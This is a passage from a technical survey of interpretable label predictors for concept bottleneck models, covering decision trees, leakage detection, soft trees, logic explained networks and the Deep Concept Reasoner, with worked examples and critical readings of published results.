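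A designer can also set a minimum number of training examples per leaf. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo varied this minimum on handwritten digits, using concepts such as length and thickness. Lowering it from 150 examples to 20 raised accuracy from 49.6% to 55.1% but increased the tree's size from 147 nodes to 795. Lowering it again to 5 added only 0.1 percentage points and increased the size to 2,455 nodes.

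### The path as an explanation

The tests along a path form a conjunction of literals, such as "round AND yellow". Any two inputs that follow the same path get the same label, whatever the values of their other concepts. Schwartz and colleagues call an explanation with this property sufficient. The five largest contributions in a linear head are not always sufficient, because the remaining concepts can change the label.

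A path is enough to determine the model's prediction, but it may describe the class poorly. In the fruit tree, the path to "banana" is just "not round", so the model would also label a cucumber a banana. CART stopped there because the training set contained no other fruit that wasn't round.

One path in Schwartz and colleagues' bird tree begins with a black bill, black upperparts, a breast that is not black and a bill that is not "all-purpose". A green kingfisher and a belted kingfisher both follow this path until a test for a grey back separates them. The tree uses predicted concepts, so a path can misdescribe a bird even when the tree predicts its species correctly.

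Paths also help people find errors. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a tree to choose a robot's next action. When the choice is wrong, they look for the path to the right action that shares the most steps with the path taken, and first check the concept tested where the two paths split. In one case, the robot chose to open a microwave that already had bread inside. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, and setting it to 1 changed the choice to closing the door.

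That example also shows a weakness of trees. A small error in one score can send the input down a completely different branch, and errors near the root are the most damaging. In a linear head, a small error changes the total only slightly.

### Size and the number of classes

Each level of tests can at most double the number of branches, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves. CUB has 200 species, so seven levels, with at most 128 leaves, are too few to give each species its own leaf, while eight levels allow 256. Schwartz and colleagues therefore chose a depth of 8. A person can follow any single prediction by reading at most eight tests, but the whole tree can contain up to 255 tests.

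The number of classes sets only a minimum. If the concepts separate the classes poorly, the tree needs several leaves for the same class.

### Thresholds on soft scores

With hard concepts, a path can usefully test each concept only once. With soft concepts, it can test the same score repeatedly at different thresholds, which allows leakage. In the earlier example, bananas scored 0.75 for "yellow", between the scores for yellow peppers and lemons, so the tests "yellow above 0.675" and "yellow below 0.825" pick out the bananas. A reader can at least see these thresholds in the tree and ask what they mean, whereas in a neural head they are hidden in the weights.

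A single threshold can leak information too, especially if training adjusts the concept scores to predict the label. Wen and colleagues adjust them by adding a loss for predicting the robot's action. Raising the weight of that loss from 0 to 1 increased the share of a coffee-making task completed before the first mistake from 44% to 80%, but reduced it from 90% to 75% on a task with a cola can. They warn that too much weight can distort the concepts. A test such as "bread inside microwave above 0.578" may then depend on more than where the bread is.

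### Greedy and unstable trees

CART can miss concepts that are useful only in combination, as in the staircase lamp example, while an exact search over whole trees can find them. On a benchmark whose label depends on how many features have a certain value, Schwartz and colleagues' exact search had an average accuracy of 72.5, compared with about 52 to 54 for greedy splitting. Each average covers versions that send different shares of the inputs to a black box.

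Exact search takes a lot of computation because finding the best tree is NP-complete. It ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, one of which had 8,124 examples and 112 features. CUB has more photographs than that and also has 112 concepts, so exact search would probably fail there too. On the 15 datasets without this parity-like structure, exact search scored only about half a point higher on average than greedy splitting, so CART is good enough for most tasks.

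Small changes in the data can also produce a different tree. In the fruit example, "yellow" and "soft" were equally good choices for the second test. If someone had marked one lemon as not yellow, "soft" would have been the better choice, and the tree would label any firm, round fruit a lemon. A change to the first test can alter everything below it.

Larger changes in the population cause more trouble. In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect heart disease on one age group after another, then tested them on the earlier groups. A decision tree had an average AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance, compared with 0.75 for boosted trees. The inputs were medical measurements rather than predicted concepts, but the same algorithm would face the same problem in a label predictor.

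One remedy is to grow a shallow tree once, freeze it and treat each leaf as a concept with a fixed rule. One network learns to predict the leaf, and a second predicts the label from the leaf probabilities. When each update included some old examples, this model reached 0.80 on earlier groups, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary tree updated the same way. The rules stay the same across updates, but they no longer guarantee the prediction, because the network can predict a different leaf from the one the rules give.

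### Locating leakage with two trees

An obvious way to look for leakage is to grow one tree on hard concepts and another on soft ones, and compare them. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that this doesn't work. Even if both trees test the same concept first, different thresholds send different examples down each branch, and the trees have little in common after that. They extend the hard tree instead:

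1. Grow a tree on the true concept values, with a minimum number of examples per leaf.
2. For each leaf, take the training examples that reach it. Replace the concepts tested on that path with the predicted probabilities, and leave the other concepts hard.
3. Try to grow a subtree from these values, with the same minimum.
4. If the subtree splits on a probability, record the information gain as the amount of leakage.

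All the examples in a leaf have the same true values for the concepts on its path, so those values can't separate them. If the probabilities can separate them, they must contain information beyond those values. Keeping the minimum group size the same rules out splits that are possible only because smaller groups are allowed.

On CUB, with 45 of the 112 concepts, the hard tree could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The subtree separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that red-headed woodpeckers get higher probabilities because their breasts are pure white, while red-bellied ones often have orange dots. This split counts as leakage by their definition, but a person can understand it and check it against the photographs.

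They also measured leakage along each path of a small tree for the digits 6, 8 and 9. When they trained the concept predictor separately, three of the 15 paths gained a subtree. The largest leak was 0.23 bits, and it raised accuracy on that path from 45% to 58%. With a jointly trained concept predictor, six paths gained a subtree. On the same path, the leak rose to 0.97 bits and accuracy to 81%.

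A large information gain can also be due to chance, because a continuous score can nearly always separate a few training examples. The risk is greatest on CUB, where a leaf could hold a single photograph. Test accuracy there rose only from 46.5% to 47.4%, while a tree that used soft scores from the first split reached 55.6%. A designer should check that each new split also improves predictions on held-out examples.

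The minimum leaf size also affects which leaks appear. On intensive-care records, with at least 150 patients per leaf, the subtree predicted a better chance of survival if the model was more than 80% sure that a patient's kidney problems were only moderate. With a minimum of 70, the tree split the same patients on a hard concept for heart condition and needed no soft scores. With a minimum of 30, it predicted a better chance of survival if the model was over 90% sure that a patient's kidney problems were severe. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take such an implausible rule as a sign of noisy concept labels.

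### Soft decision trees

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) makes a tree differentiable by replacing each yes/no test with a probability. A node takes the right branch with probability σ(β(w·x + b)), where σ is the sigmoid function, x is the input, w and b are learned, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its leaf, and each leaf stores a fixed distribution over the classes.

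The tree can average the distributions of all its leaves, weighted by their probabilities, or use only the most probable leaf. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but they used the most probable leaf because explaining an average involves every node. At depth 8, that means 255 nodes instead of the eight on the path to one leaf.

Reading only the path to the most probable leaf can mislead. Suppose the first node gives the left branch a probability of 0.55 and the right branch 0.45. The left branch divides evenly between two leaves, giving each 0.275, while the right branch sends 90% of its share to one leaf, giving it 0.405. The most probable leaf is on the right, although the left branch had the higher probability at the first node. To understand why that leaf is the most probable, a person has to compare it with the others.

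Morales Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales (2024), in *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models*, use a soft tree as the label predictor and train it together with the concept predictor. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) reports that every node in this tree receives all the concepts and every leaf contributes to the prediction. With 112 concepts, a full soft tree of depth 8 would have 255 × 112 = 28,560 weights, more than the 22,400 in a dense linear head for CUB. Each node also has the same problems of scale and correlation as any other linear predictor.

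### Limiting the concepts at each node

Wang and Paschke's own model gives each node only some of the concepts. They average CLIP's image features for each class, cluster the averages into a hierarchy and merge groups that are hard to separate. The hierarchy then stays fixed, with one leaf per class. A language model suggests concepts, and a regression with an L1 penalty selects a few for each node.

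At each node, a softmax over a weighted sum of the local concept scores gives the probability of each branch. A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned correction factor. If the branches leading to "cat" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. Ignoring the correction factor, no other class can exceed 0.28, so the concepts on the path are enough to explain the prediction. When no path has a probability above one half, the prediction also depends on concepts elsewhere in the tree.

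Wang and Paschke compared the model with LaBo, a flat linear model, using the same number of concepts in total. They also replaced the concepts with random phrases. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Model | Concepts per class | Accuracy | Accuracy with random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Concept Flow | 7 | 91.6 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat | 58 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| CUB | Concept Flow | 109 | 65.7 | 47.1 |
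| CUB | Flat | 358 | 65.1 | 52.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the hierarchy makes it much harder to succeed with meaningless concepts. The difference on CUB is smaller, and 109 concepts per class are still too many to read. The flat models had no sparsity penalty, so this comparison doesn't show that a hierarchy is more concise than a sparse linear head. The trees had only four internal nodes, so on CUB an average node had about 50 branches. Deeper trees had fewer concepts per node and lower accuracy.

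The group names also need checking, because a language model adds them after the clustering. For example, the path for one photograph of a belted kingfisher passes through "Songbirds & Passerines", although kingfishers are neither. The explanation also lists "orange streaks", which are not in the photograph.

### A tree and a linear head on the same concepts

Wen and colleagues compared a tree of depth 7 with a sparse linear head on four robot tasks. Both used the same scores for 11 to 21 concepts, such as "fridge door open", from the current step and the previous one. Completion is the share of the task's steps before the first wrong choice, averaged over five training runs:

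| Task | Possible actions | Tests in the tree | Average path | Nonzero linear weights | Completion, tree | Completion, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing food | 9 | 8 | 3.2 | 143 | 95% | 100% |
| Heating bread | 5 | 13 | 3.8 | 96 | 85% | 80% |
| Pouring cola | 7 | 18 | 4.1 | 119 | 95% | 87% |
| Making coffee | 8 | 55 | 5.8 | 152 | 37% | 18% |

The tree is smaller on every task, and each choice depends on about three to six tests. For storing food, it has eight tests for nine actions, which is the minimum. For coffee, it has 55 tests for eight actions and still makes mistakes early.

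However, the linear head was hardly sparse. On the bread task, it kept about 19 of the 22 possible weights for each action, so a stronger penalty might have produced a much shorter explanation.

Wen and colleagues also report that a few concepts dominate the tree's paths, while the linear head spreads its weights more evenly. But they measured a concept's importance by how often it appears on paths in the tree and by the size of its weights in the linear head, so the two results are not directly comparable. They also kept only the linear head's most important concepts, set the rest to zero, and found that it needed about 12 of the 14 concepts to recover its performance on the cola task and nearly all 11 on the bread task. But Wong and colleagues had already shown on ImageNet that cutting down a trained dense head loses far more accuracy than training a sparse one.

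These results may not carry over to recognising many similar classes. The robot always had to perform the same sequence of actions for a given task, and many of the concepts directly describe whether a step is complete. Wen and colleagues recorded only five training episodes per task and tested on five or ten. The coffee result is especially uncertain, with a spread of 17 points between training runs. A tree of depth 7 has at most 128 leaves, too few for each species in CUB to have its own.

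## Extracting logic rules from a trained network

A designer can use a neural network as the label predictor instead of a tree and, after training, write down what it does as a logic formula. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the formula short by training the network to rely on only a few concepts for each class and extracting the formula from those.

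### The procedure

Each class gets its own first layer, so different classes can rely on different concepts. For one class, the steps are:

1. Add up the absolute values of all the weights leaving concept j. This sum is the concept's relevance, γ_j = ‖W_j‖₁.
2. Turn the relevances into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax with temperature τ: α_j = e^(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l e^(γ_l/τ). A low temperature gives most of the share to the most relevant concept.
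3. Divide every share by the largest one. The top concept now has a rescaled relevance of 1.
4. Multiply each concept score by its rescaled relevance, then apply the weights W and the rest of the network.
5. Train on the usual label loss plus λ times the entropy of the shares, H(α) = −Σ α_j log α_j, which is lowest when a single concept has the whole share.
6. After training, keep only the concepts with a rescaled relevance of at least 0.5. Threshold their scores and the network's output at 0.5.
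7. Run a set of examples through the network and record the results in an empirical truth table. Each row holds the true/false values of the kept concepts and the network's yes/no answer.
8. Turn each "yes" row into a conjunction, negating the concepts that are false.
9. Rank the conjunctions by how many examples they cover and join them with OR, for as long as this improves the formula's accuracy on validation data. The result is in disjunctive normal form, and standard algorithms can simplify it.

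Steps 2 and 3 give a rescaled relevance of e^(−(γ_max − γ_j)/τ), where γ_max is the largest relevance. A concept therefore enters the formula exactly when its relevance is within τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, of the largest. This margin is about 0.5 on CUB, where τ = 0.7. For recognising odd and even digits, Barbiero and colleagues used τ = 5, which gives a margin of about 3.5, so even a concept whose weights are all zero enters the formula if the largest relevance is below 3.5.

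The same expression may explain why an L1 penalty works less well here than an entropy penalty. L1 shrinks all the weights, which brings the relevances closer together and pushes the rescaled values towards 1. In a small test, the label was the exclusive or of the first two of four inputs. The irrelevant third input had a rescaled relevance of 0.99 with the L1 penalty and about zero with the entropy penalty.

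### A worked example

Suppose the network for "banana" has a single hidden unit, with weights of 3 for "yellow", −2.8 for "round" and 0.5 for "soft" and a constant of −1.5. It predicts "banana" if the total is positive. With τ = 1, the first steps give:

| Concept | Relevance γ | Share α | Rescaled relevance | In the formula? | Weight × rescaled relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 3.0 | 0.53 | 1.00 | yes | 3.00 |
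| "round" | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.82 | yes | −2.29 |
| "soft" | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | no | 0.04 |

The network therefore computes 3 × "yellow" − 2.29 × "round" + 0.04 × "soft" − 1.5. Five photographs produce this truth table:

| Photograph | "yellow" | "round" | "soft" | Total | Row: yellow, round → banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe banana | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Firm banana | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1, 0 → 1 |
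| Lemon | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.58 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| Cherry | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −3.50 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| Lemon in poor light | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.61 | 1, 0 → 0 |

Both "yes" rows give the same conjunction, so the formula for a banana is "yellow AND NOT round".

If "soft" had passed the cutoff, the two bananas would have produced different conjunctions, one ending in "AND soft" and the other in "AND NOT soft". Simplification removes a concept when two conjunctions differ only in whether that concept is true, so it would merge these two into "yellow AND NOT round".

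### Where the formula and the network disagree

The formula omits "soft", but the network still receives it at 8% of its strength. Suppose two photographs both score 0.60 for "yellow" and 0.14 for "round", but one scores 0.9 for "soft" and the other 0.1. The network classifies the first as a banana, with a total of 0.016, and rejects the second, with a total of −0.017. The formula gives the same answer for both. Here "soft" matters only when the total is close to zero, but a concept with a rescaled relevance of 0.49 would also be missing from the formula and could change many predictions.

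Thresholding causes a larger error in the table. The lemon in poor light has the same true/false values as the bananas, so the formula labels it a banana, but the network rejects it because its "yellow" score is lower and its "round" score is higher. Any leakage in the scores can influence the network in the same way without appearing in the formula. A decision tree would show this dependence. For example, one that Barbiero and colleagues trained on digits tests whether the score for "nine" is below about 0.00002.

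The table also has no row for a fruit that is neither yellow nor round, such as a cucumber, so the formula is false there by default, whatever the network would predict. In *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), a paper on the wider family of such methods, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that training enforces the match only on the sampled inputs, and they assume that it extends to unseen combinations.

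Step 9 can add another mismatch. It keeps a conjunction only if this makes the formula more accurate, and Barbiero and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the true labels, not with the network's predictions. The step may therefore leave out a conjunction that describes a consistent mistake by the network, although someone checking the model would want to see it.

A designer can close these gaps by changing the network. Cutting the connections from the dropped concepts removes their influence, and feeding in hard concepts (0 or 1) stops the network from using score information that the rules lose. If four concepts remain, for example, the designer can run all 16 combinations through the network and use the complete truth table to write a formula that always matches its yes/no output. The network may need retraining after these changes and may lose accuracy.

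Each formula opens with "for every input", and the rest is propositional logic, which combines true/false statements about one input with AND, OR and NOT. Barbiero and colleagues describe the formulas as first-order logic, but only the opening words fit that description. The formulas cannot describe objects and the relations between them, as first-order logic can in statements such as "some fruit in the bowl is larger than all the others".

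### Four case studies

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- MIMIC-II: predicting from 90 clinical features whether an intensive-care patient will recover.
- V-Dem: telling electoral democracies from other regimes, using 82 political indices such as freedom of expression.
- Digits: deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with the ten digits as concepts.
- CUB: naming the bird species from 108 concepts, after a majority vote within each species.

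They compared the network with a decision tree and a Bayesian rule list, which is an ordered series of if-then rules chosen from a large set of candidates. They also tested a random forest, which combines many trees, and an ordinary neural network. These are the accuracies in percent, with the rule-list figures as Ciravegna and colleagues report them for the same tasks:

| Model | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | Digits | CUB |
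|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | 79.05 | 94.51 | 99.81 | 92.95 |
| Decision tree | 77.53 | 85.61 | 99.75 | 81.62 |
| Bayesian rule list | 76.40 | 91.23 | 99.80 | 90.79 |
| Random forest | 78.88 | 93.08 | 99.96 | 91.88 |
| Neural network | 77.81 | 94.53 | 99.72 | 93.10 |

On every task, the entropy-based network is about as accurate as the ordinary neural network or slightly better, so it loses little accuracy by relying on fewer concepts. It is clearly more accurate than the tree only on V-Dem and CUB. On MIMIC-II the difference is 1.5 points, with standard errors of about 1.4 for both models.

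The trees had a height limit to keep their rules short. It was five levels on three of the tasks, which may explain part of the gap on V-Dem. On CUB it was 30, so it probably explains little of the 11-point gap there. Ciravegna and colleagues give the limit as five on every task but report the same tree accuracy on CUB. A limit of five cannot be right for CUB, because a tree with five levels can predict at most 32 of the 200 species.

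None of the comparisons includes a linear head. Since a linear head is almost perfect on the true CUB concepts, these results don't show that CUB needs a neural network.

### The accuracy on CUB

The figure of 92.95% is surprisingly high. The concept predictor was a ResNet10, a small ten-layer image network that Barbiero and colleagues trained from scratch. The neural network that scored 93.10% was the same kind of model, but it predicted the species directly from the photograph. The standard network of Koh and colleagues reached only 82.5% on CUB, so a ResNet10 trained from scratch would have beaten it by more than ten points.

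The evaluation method may explain this. Barbiero and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They do not say whether they retrained the ResNet each time. If they trained it once on all the photographs, its training data included every test photograph, and both scores are too high. The comparison between label predictors would still be useful, because they all received the same concept scores. But until it is known how the ResNet was trained, readers can't safely compare the 92.95% with accuracies from other experiments on CUB.

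### Fidelity, length and consistency

The next table describes the extracted formulas. Fidelity is the agreement between the formula and the network on test data. Formula accuracy is an average of F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of a class's members that match the formula) and precision (the share of matches that belong to the class).

| | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | Digits | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
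| Fidelity (%) | 79.11 | 90.90 | 99.63 | 99.86 |
| Formula accuracy (mean F1, %) | 66.93 | 89.88 | 99.62 | 95.24 |
| Consistency across folds (%) | 28.75 | 46.25 | 100.00 | 35.52 |
| Terms per formula | 3.5 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 3.7 |
| Terms per formula, decision tree | 66.6 | 30.2 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| Terms per formula, rule list | 57.7 | 145.7 | 1352.3 | 8.9 |

On MIMIC-II, the formula's prediction differs from the network's for about one patient in five. The possible causes are features below the cutoff, combinations that never occurred in the examples, and conjunctions that step 9 left out. Thresholding can't be the cause, because the researchers had already converted the clinical measurements into yes/no categories.

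The two formulas for MIMIC-II can also contradict each other. One predicts recovery for patients with no liver disease, no stroke and no cancer. The other predicts no recovery for patients who have cancer, or who are old and had an abnormal amount of intravenous fluid on the first day. An old patient with abnormal fluids and none of the three diseases satisfies both formulas, while a younger patient with liver disease but no cancer satisfies neither. The method extracts a formula for each class separately, so it can produce such cases, and a reader then can't work out the prediction from the formulas.

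The fidelity of 99.86% on CUB is hard to interpret, because Barbiero and colleagues do not explain how they average over the 200 species. If each species counts as a separate yes/no question, a formula that is never true would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time. The 0.14% of answers on which the formulas and the network disagree would then equal, in number, more than a quarter of the photographs of a typical species. An earlier logic network scored only 77% on the same data, which suggests that either the measure was stricter or the formulas were true far too often. The heading "out-of-distribution fidelity" is also misleading, since the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples.

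Formula accuracy on CUB is not comparable with model accuracy either. The decision tree predicts directly from its rules, yet its model accuracy is 81.62% and its formula accuracy is 89.36%. Neither number measures how often the 200 formulas together pick out the right species and no other, which is what a user would want to know.

The bird formulas are short. The one for the yellow-headed blackbird is "yellow forehead AND mainly black". Like a path in a decision tree, it separates the species from the other 199 but does not fully describe the bird.

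The length comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees. The tree's formula for recovery on MIMIC-II begins with two conjunctions of five literals each that differ only in whether first-day intravenous fluid was normal. Merging them would replace ten literals with four, so the researchers evidently did not simplify the tree's formula. People also read a tree one path at a time, but this count includes every path that leads to the class.

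On digits, the network's formula for "even" is much longer than it needs to be. It has five conjunctions, one per even digit, and each lists all ten concepts ("zero AND NOT one AND NOT two" and so on). The high temperature and a very weak entropy penalty (λ = 10⁻⁷) kept every concept in the formula. Ordinary simplification can't shorten it, because that merges conjunctions that differ in one concept, and any two of these differ in two. For every input with exactly one digit, "NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine" gives the same answer with a tenth of the terms.

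Those 50 terms also cover very few cases. Ten concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and the formulas for "even" and "odd" are each true for only five of them. If a badly written digit leaves all ten scores below 0.5, both formulas are false, but the network still produces an output.

Consistency measures how similar the formulas from the five folds are. PyTorch Explain's code documentation, *Logic explanation metrics*, defines it as the average frequency of the concepts across the formulas. With five formulas, the minimum score is 20%, when no two share a concept, so 35.52% on CUB means that an average concept appears in fewer than two of the five. On V-Dem, rule lists score 73% and Barbiero and colleagues' method scores 46%, although they describe it as close behind rule lists on this measure.

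A formula can be correct even when consistency is low, because several sets of concepts may separate the same species equally well, and the network may use a different set each time it is trained. But a reader who has studied the formulas for one trained network has to study new ones after retraining.

The settings offer limited control over formula length. When Barbiero and colleagues varied λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ on V-Dem, the formulas had between 1.6 and 3.3 terms, with no steady trend, although a larger λ should in theory leave fewer concepts. Formula accuracy ranged from 86% to 90%.

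### Other logic explained networks

The entropy-based network belongs to a family called logic explained networks. All of them extract formulas from truth tables, but they differ in how they limit the number of concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues compare three other designs:

- The ψ network keeps only a few connections into every unit, typically between two and nine. Each unit, including the hidden ones, gets its own small formula, and substituting these into one another gives the formula for the class.
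- The μ network removes the least relevant input concepts halfway through training and leaves the hidden layers alone. It then continues training without them.
- The ReLU network removes nothing. For any one input, each of its units is either switched on or off, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the concepts. The method keeps the concepts with the largest weights for that input and repeats this for every example.

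The table adds the entropy-based results from Barbiero and colleagues. Accuracy and fidelity are in percent:

| Network | Accuracy, MIMIC-II | Fidelity, MIMIC-II | Accuracy, CUB | Fidelity, CUB | Terms per formula, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 77.2 | 51.6 | 91.9 | 77.3 | 16.0 |
| μ | 80.0 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 14.7 |
| ReLU | 80.1 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| Entropy-based | 79.1 | 79.1 | 92.95 | 99.9 | 3.7 |

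The ψ network should be the easiest to read because every unit has a formula, but its formulas are the least faithful, probably because small errors build up as the method combines them. The ReLU network is as powerful as an ordinary network, but two birds of the same species can end up with different concepts, which makes the formula for the species long.

Cutting connections may produce formulas that match the network more closely than weakening them does. The μ network, which cuts connections, has formulas that match it for 88% of patients, compared with 79% for the entropy-based network, which still receives features that its formulas leave out. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different numbers of folds, and on CUB the entropy-based network's formulas match better. A practical drawback of the μ network is that all its outputs share one set of concepts,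 so CUB requires 200 separate small networks.

Ciravegna and colleagues also show that a formula's meaning depends on the training loss. If the loss penalises only missed members of a class, such as bananas, the formula lists conditions that every banana should meet. If it penalises only false alarms, anything that meets the conditions should be a banana. The usual cross-entropy loss, which they use in all their experiments with labels, penalises both errors. For a safety check, a formula learned by penalising only false alarms might be more useful than a less reliable one learned by penalising both errors.

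These networks can also explain other models. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) trains an entropy-based network to imitate a graph neural network, a model that classifies structures such as molecules. The paper makes the concepts true/false before the logic network receives them and switches off the relevance weighting, which removes two of the causes of disagreement in the banana example. On three datasets, the formulas predicted the correct class 98%, 83% and 84% of the time.

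Shortening a formula can also change its meaning. Azzolin and colleagues leave negated concepts out of their published formulas to save space. For molecules that may cause mutations, with two learned concepts P₀ and P₁, this gives one class the formula "P₁ OR (P₀ AND P₁)" and the other "P₀". Taken literally, these formulas put a molecule with both concepts in both classes. Restoring the negation changes the second formula to "P₀ AND NOT P₁" and removes the conflict.

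Some later hybrid models use entropy-based networks as experts and route each input to one of them.

### Building the logic into the network

Two papers from 2025 avoid extraction by making logical operations part of the label predictor. *LogicCBMs* connects the concepts to the label through differentiable logic operations, so the model learns which operations to use while it learns to classify. The paper notes that logic explained networks obtain their formulas only after training, from a table of thresholded concepts.

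*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) uses layers of AND and OR units, each of which estimates the probability that a concept is present. AND units also allow for unobserved necessary concepts, and OR units allow for unobserved sufficient ones. In the fruit example, the formula for "banana", "yellow AND NOT round", is also true of a yellow pepper. An AND unit could allow for an unobserved condition and give "banana" a probability below 1, whereas an extracted formula can only be true or false.

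When a model uses logic operations to compute the label, a reader can inspect those operations instead of an approximation of them. But operations trained by gradient descent usually work on values between 0 and 1. If a designer rounds those values to get a clean formula, the formula can differ from the model, so its fidelity still needs checking.

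## Generating a separate rule for each example

An extracted formula only approximates the network it comes from, so the two can disagree. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) avoids this by generating a logic rule for each input and using that rule to compute the label. Barbiero and colleagues introduced DCR in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), which is also the source of the banana example. Neural networks build each rule from the concept embeddings, but the rule itself uses only the concepts' truth values, which are the probabilities from the concept predictor.

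### Building and evaluating a rule

Each class has its own pair of small networks. For the class "banana", the steps are:

1. The concept predictor gives each concept i a truth value cᵢ between 0 and 1 and an embedding eᵢ.
2. One network takes eᵢ and outputs the concept's role φᵢ. A role of 1 means the concept appears in the rule as it is, and 0 means it appears negated.
3. The other network takes eᵢ and outputs the concept's relevance ψᵢ. A relevance of 1 puts the concept in the rule, and 0 leaves it out.
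4. The literal for concept i is ℓᵢ = (φᵢ ⇔ cᵢ), which is high when the role and the truth value agree.
5. The model replaces each literal with (NOT ψᵢ) OR ℓᵢ, which is 1 for an irrelevant concept.
6. It joins the results with AND.

These values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the model needs fuzzy logic, which extends AND, OR and NOT to such numbers. Barbiero and colleagues use the Gödel operators, in which AND is the minimum, OR is the maximum and NOT x is 1 − x. The steps then become

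ℓᵢ = min{max(1 − φᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, φᵢ)}

y = minᵢ max(1 − ψᵢ, ℓᵢ).

For a photograph of a banana, the numbers might be:

| Concept | Truth value | Role | Relevance | Literal | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "soft" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| "round" | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "yellow" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The rule is "yellow AND NOT round", and the score for "banana" is min(1, 0.8, 0.8) = 0.8.

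Only the weakest literal affects a Gödel score. If "yellow" rose to 0.95, the score would stay at 0.8 because of "round". The weakest value can also come from one of the networks. If the role of "yellow" were 0.7 instead of 1, its literal and the final score would both be 0.7, although no concept has that truth value.

For a yes/no label, the Gödel operators make the printed rule exact, because rounding every number to 0 or 1 before evaluating the rule gives the same answer as rounding the final score, unless some value is exactly 0.5. Other fuzzy operators lack this property. For example, if AND is multiplication, literals of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.48, so the model answers "no" although both literals round to true.

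### Controlling the length of the rule

The relevance network gives each concept a raw score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares pᵢ. If γᵢ = log pᵢ and γ̄ is the average of these logarithms over all k concepts, the relevance is

ψᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τγ̄),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The designer sets τ, and a higher value gives longer rules. With raw scores of −1 for "soft" and 2 for each of the others, the relevances are:

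| τ | "soft" | "round" | "yellow" | Concepts in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 | "round", "yellow" |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | all three |

At τ = 0, the relevance is pᵢ/(1 + pᵢ), which never exceeds 0.5. Every rule is therefore an empty conjunction, which is true of every input. No γᵢ is positive, so when τ is at least k, τγ̄ is no larger than the sum of all the γ values, and that sum is no larger than any single γᵢ. Every relevance is then at least 0.5.

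Barbiero and colleagues report τ = 100 for every task except digit addition. The other tasks had between two and 30 concepts, and with τ = 100 their formula should put every concept in every rule. The average rule lengths on their three synthetic tasks match this. But they report one concept out of three on CelebA and about 14 out of 30 on a dataset of molecules, so they must have used other settings there or counted length differently.

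### Pooling the rules

Barbiero and colleagues describe a whole class by collecting the rules generated for the training examples, rounding them to true/false form and joining them with OR. For a digit sum of 17, this gives "(9 AND 8) OR (8 AND 9)", where each pair lists the two digits in order.

The rules pooled from 10,000 training examples of digit addition included a correct rule for each of the 100 pairs of digits and one incorrect rule. For a 3 followed by a 6, 89 examples produced a rule for the sum 9 and one produced a rule for the sum 8. When the rules are joined with OR, that single example makes the formula for 8 true for every 3 followed by a 6. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the count of 1 makes the mistake easy to spot, so a designer should keep the counts beside the rules.

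### Results in the original paper

DCR's AUC was up to about 25% better than that of the readable baselines, which were logistic regression and decision trees on truth values. The gains were largest on two tasks where those baselines were at a disadvantage by design.

In the Dot task, the input describes two arrows. Each concept records whether one arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label is whether the two arrows point roughly the same way as each other. The concepts often don't determine the label. In the CelebA task, the researchers trained the models on the three most common face attributes and tested them on a set of three that included only one of these. DCR can handle new concepts because it applies the same networks to any concept's embedding. The baselines need a fixed list of concepts, so the researchers filled the gaps with zeros, and those models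 performed close to chance.

DCR scored 97.4% on digit addition without digit labels. Four systems that were given the rules of addition scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. To make the unlabelled concepts meaningful, the researchers forced them to be almost exactly true or false and trained an extra network to predict the sum from them alone. They then matched the concepts to digits by hand.

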